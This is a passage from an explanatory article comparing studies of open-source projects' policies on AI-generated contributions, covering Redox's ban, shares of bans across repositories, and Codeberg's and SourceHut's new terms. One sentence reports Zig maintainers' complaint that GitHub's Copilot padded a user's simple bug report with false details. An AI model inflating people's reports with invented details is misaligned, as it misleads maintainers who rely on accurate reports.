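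Redox's penalties are common. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work, including 91 that close pull requests with little or no review and 39 that ban or block people. But many projects reserve bans for people who repeatedly send bad work, while Redox bans people for trying to get around its rule. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, punishes concealment less severely. It allows AI but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect undisclosed use.

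### Why the studies give different shares

In May, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) had reported a higher share of restrictive policies. Hora and Robbes searched the 1,000 most-starred active repositories and found 752 with contribution guides, 158 of which mentioned AI. After they read these and removed false matches, 113 remained. They also found 13 files devoted to AI rules. Some projects had both, so the total was 118 projects. Of these, 60 welcomed AI, 32 permitted it and 26 (22%) discouraged it.

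The "discouraged" category includes both PostgREST, a tool for putting a database on the web, which forbids any content created with AI assistance, and the social network software Mastodon, whose developers wrote only that they "generally do not encourage" such contributions. The September study counted policies that forbid AI, so a policy as mild as Mastodon's may have fallen into a different category there. If eight of the 26 discouraging policies fell short of a ban, the share forbidding AI in May would have been 15%, the same as in September.

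Hora and colleagues note that the share of permissive policies rose from 78% to 83% between the two studies, and they see no sign of a move towards restriction. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend, because for the second study they changed the categories, doubled the number of repositories and added 36 projects by hand.

The March study, by Yang and colleagues, classified 14 of its 67 projects, or 21%, as prohibitionist. The researchers first screened the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub and found 37 with explicit rules on generative AI. They then read the discussions behind those rules and followed links to other projects' policies, which added another 30. This method is good for finding rare policies, but it favours those that other projects cite, probably including early bans such as NetBSD's and QEMU's. The researchers warn that their figures do not estimate how common each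 approach is.

The researchers also classified projects by their main line of reasoning, not by whether they allowed AI. Prohibitionist projects consider some generated work too risky to review. Another 40 projects accept generated work under special rules about disclosure, responsibility or testing. The remaining 13 apply their ordinary quality standards and mostly ignore which tools people used. Two researchers classified every project independently and disagreed mostly about which of the two permissive groups a project belonged in, so the number of prohibitionist projects is fairly reliable.

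About 17 of the 40 projects with special rules refused some generated work without being prohibitionist, for example by rejecting unverified security reports or pull requests written entirely by a model. Together with 13 of the prohibitionist projects, about 30 of 67, or 45%, exclude at least some generated work. The study's figure for bans is therefore either 21% or 45%, depending on whether partial bans count.

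### Reasons and alternatives

Yang and colleagues found seven areas of concern in the projects' documents. Four are familiar from COSMIC, NetBSD and Rust: the time reviewers spend on code, empty machine-written messages, vague bug reports, and doubts about copyright. The other three are false security reports, rewards that encourage people to submit them, and the design of hosting platforms. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because the payments gave people a reason to invent problems. Zig's maintainers complained that GitHub's Copilot turned a user's simple explanation of a bug into a long text with false details. They moved the project to Codeberg, another hosting service, where they expected fewer violations of their ban.

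Banning is one of twelve strategies in the study. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in their test results. The researchers advise maintainers to identify their main problem before choosing a strategy. For copyright worries, they recommend a ban or checks on where contributions come from. For overloaded reviewers, they recommend limits on the size or number of submissions. Without knowing Redox's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a milder rule would have been enough.

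### Projects with no written policy

The researchers found no AI policy for 1,755 (88%) of the 2,000 repositories in the September study. The 42 bans on generated code account for 14.9% of the projects with a policy, but only 2.1% of all 2,036 projects in the sample, including the 36 additions. Policies that permit or encourage generated code account for 83.3% of projects with a policy and 11.5% of all projects. In the May study, 2.6% of all projects discourage AI, including those with policies as mild as Mastodon's.

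The true shares are probably a little higher because the search could miss policies. The researchers found 775 repositories with instruction files for coding agents but read only the 118 that contained the word "policy". The search could also miss a project that publishes its rules only on its own website.

A project without a policy hasn't necessarily agreed to accept generated code. In early 2026, Debian's developers discussed voting on AI-assisted contributions, but they shelved the idea in March, the month Redox's ban became public. This left Debian with neither a ban nor a general permission, so its developers still had to judge generated work under their existing rules. The project's thousand or so developers have very different views, and leaving the question open may have been easier than finding a text that most of them would support.

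Written policies are also new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 AI policy files in a wider set of 10,000 repositories. Projects had created eight of the files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half. Most of the revisions whose purpose was clear tightened quality checks or clarified duties such as disclosure, but the developers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed a ban on generated pull requests. The totals have also changed since the study, because COSMIC adopted a full ban in October and QEMU dropped its own in December.

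### A count that includes projects without policies

Phil Eaton's *Source-available projects and their AI contribution policies* (2 March 2026) avoids the denominator problem by counting projects whether or not they had a policy. Of 112 major projects with public source code, four (3.6%) banned AI-assisted commits: NetBSD, GIMP, Zig and QEMU. That share is close to the recalculated shares from the other studies. Eaton also found AI-assisted commits in 70 of the projects (62.5%), including Linux, curl and the database MariaDB. At least 38 projects had neither a ban nor a visible AI-assisted commit.

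One AI-assisted commit is enough to put a project among the 70, so the 62.5% measures how widespread such commits were, not how much code they contained. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 commits from 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found only dozens that listed a machine as the author. This is a low estimate of AI use because programmers can commit a model's output under their own names.

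Counts like these also depend on the month. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found 97 commits that named Claude Code as co-author in December 2025 and 2,037 in March 2026, while the number of repositories with such commits rose from 39 to 190. But commits by GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 745 in March to 208 in July, and some projects used the agent for a month and then stopped. Eaton's count came just before commits naming Claude Code reached their March level, so a later count of projects with AI-assisted commits might well have exceeded 70.

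### How well popular projects represent Redox

The three policy studies started from popular projects, which are much larger than Redox. In the September study, the median repository with a policy had 328 contributors, while Redox's main repository had 97 by September 2024. Popular projects attract more strangers, which gives them more reason to write a policy. They may also have more reviewers and corporate backing, which could make a full ban less attractive.

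A search of GitHub can also miss projects that, like Redox, host their code elsewhere. The *Slopfree Software Index*, a list of software projects that ban LLM-written code, includes the social media app Tusky, hosted on Codeberg, and the programming language Fennel, hosted on SourceHut. The list shows that bans exist outside GitHub's most popular projects, but not how common they are, because nobody has counted the small projects without a ban.

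RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* tracks 86 organisations, and most of those with a formal policy permit AI. Among the tracked organisations, bans were at first most common in low-level systems software, which includes operating systems such as Redox. RedMonk links this to a shortage of reviewers' time. By April 2026, bans had spread to desktop programs such as GIMP and to the game engine LÖVE. RedMonk found policies partly through readers' tips, so its totals are no better than the index's for estimating how common bans are overall.

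### Rules for a whole hosting service

A hosting service can set terms for thousands of projects at once, as Codeberg, a German non-profit association, did in July 2026. According to Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, 358 members voted for a change to its terms, 144 voted against and 14 abstained.

Of the Codeberg members who voted yes or no, 71% supported the ban. Turnout was around half of the active members, so the 358 who voted for it were about 35% of active members. Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, called it a complete ban and mistakenly gave its support as over 70% of all members. Codeberg's ordinary users can't vote unless they join the association.

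Codeberg's ban is also partial. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* quotes the new clause, which forbids sharing projects that "mostly consist of code" written by generative AI tools. The stated reasons are unclear copyright and the lack of safeguards against harmful code. A project can still accept or even invite generated patches, as long as they don't make up most of its code.

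Codeberg also published informal guidelines. Projects with an active community or a long history predating LLMs are unlikely to be affected, and moderators will probably tolerate small experiments. Projects that agents create on their own, or that use far more storage and computing than their few developers could need if working by hand, may no longer be welcome. Codeberg won't spend much time scanning for violations and doesn't plan mass deletions.

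Cost was a large part of Codeberg's argument. It complained of projects with one developer and almost no users that consumed as many resources as its largest communities. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) also reported that a drive that once cost the association about €700 now costs €3,700.

One of Codeberg's guidelines helps projects with bans like Redox's. It lists people who send LLM contributions in violation of a project's policy among those who may no longer be welcome. Codeberg hosts Zig, so someone who ignores Zig's ban risks trouble with both. Redox doesn't get this support because it hosts its own code.

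In *Codeberg Divides* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher accepted Codeberg's right to make the rule but objected that a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the software it carries. He argued that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse in these respects than a corporation. The word "mostly" in the rule supports his objection somewhat, since a project's owner may not know whether a model wrote 40% or 60% of the code. A project that has to leave Codeberg must move its code, issues and contributors, which is more disruptive than having one merge request rejected.

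SourceHut, a smaller hosting service, announced stricter terms on 27 August. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) wrote that staff made the decision after a public discussion, without a vote. DeVault acknowledged that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them. SourceHut had practical complaints much like Codeberg's, but DeVault wrote that its reasons were mainly political and ethical, and that the biggest concern was the effect on the climate.

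According to Hårek's *Goodbye SourceHut*, SourceHut's terms, which took effect on 10 September, prohibit original content that people write with LLMs and content that makes LLMs easier to use. The second prohibition could exclude a coding assistant that someone wrote entirely by hand. People may still use a model privately to review their work or answer questions, though SourceHut discourages it. Like Codeberg, SourceHut won't search projects for violations.

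SourceHut's terms don't include the qualifier "mostly", so they come close to imposing a ban like Redox's on every project the service hosts. At least one user, Hårek, decided to leave because of the terms. Hårek relied on LLMs for routine programming and proofreading and did not intend to stop.

### Whether Redox influenced other projects

No available source shows that another project or hosting service adopted its rule because of Redox, though people who follow the subject did notice the ban. RedMonk added Redox to its list of bans on 18 March, after tips from two readers and eight days after the policy appeared on Hacker News.

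SourceHut's announcement is better evidence of one policy influencing another, because DeVault opened it by mentioning Codeberg's decision a month earlier. He added that SourceHut had been considering a similar step for some time, so Codeberg may have affected the timing more than the decision itself. Codeberg's post doesn't mention Redox, and its rule covers which projects it will host, not which patches a project should accept.

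COSMIC is the project most likely to have been influenced by Redox, because Jeremy Soller has a role in both, but Redox isn't among the reported reasons for COSMIC's ban. AerynOS and Redox introduced their bans in the same month. Either may have copied the other, or the two small teams may have reacted separately to the same problem.

Yang and colleagues' method of following references between policies could help settle the question. They analysed the texts available in February 2026, which was too early to find links to the Redox rule. Repeating the study now could show whether later policies, or the discussions behind them, cite Redox.
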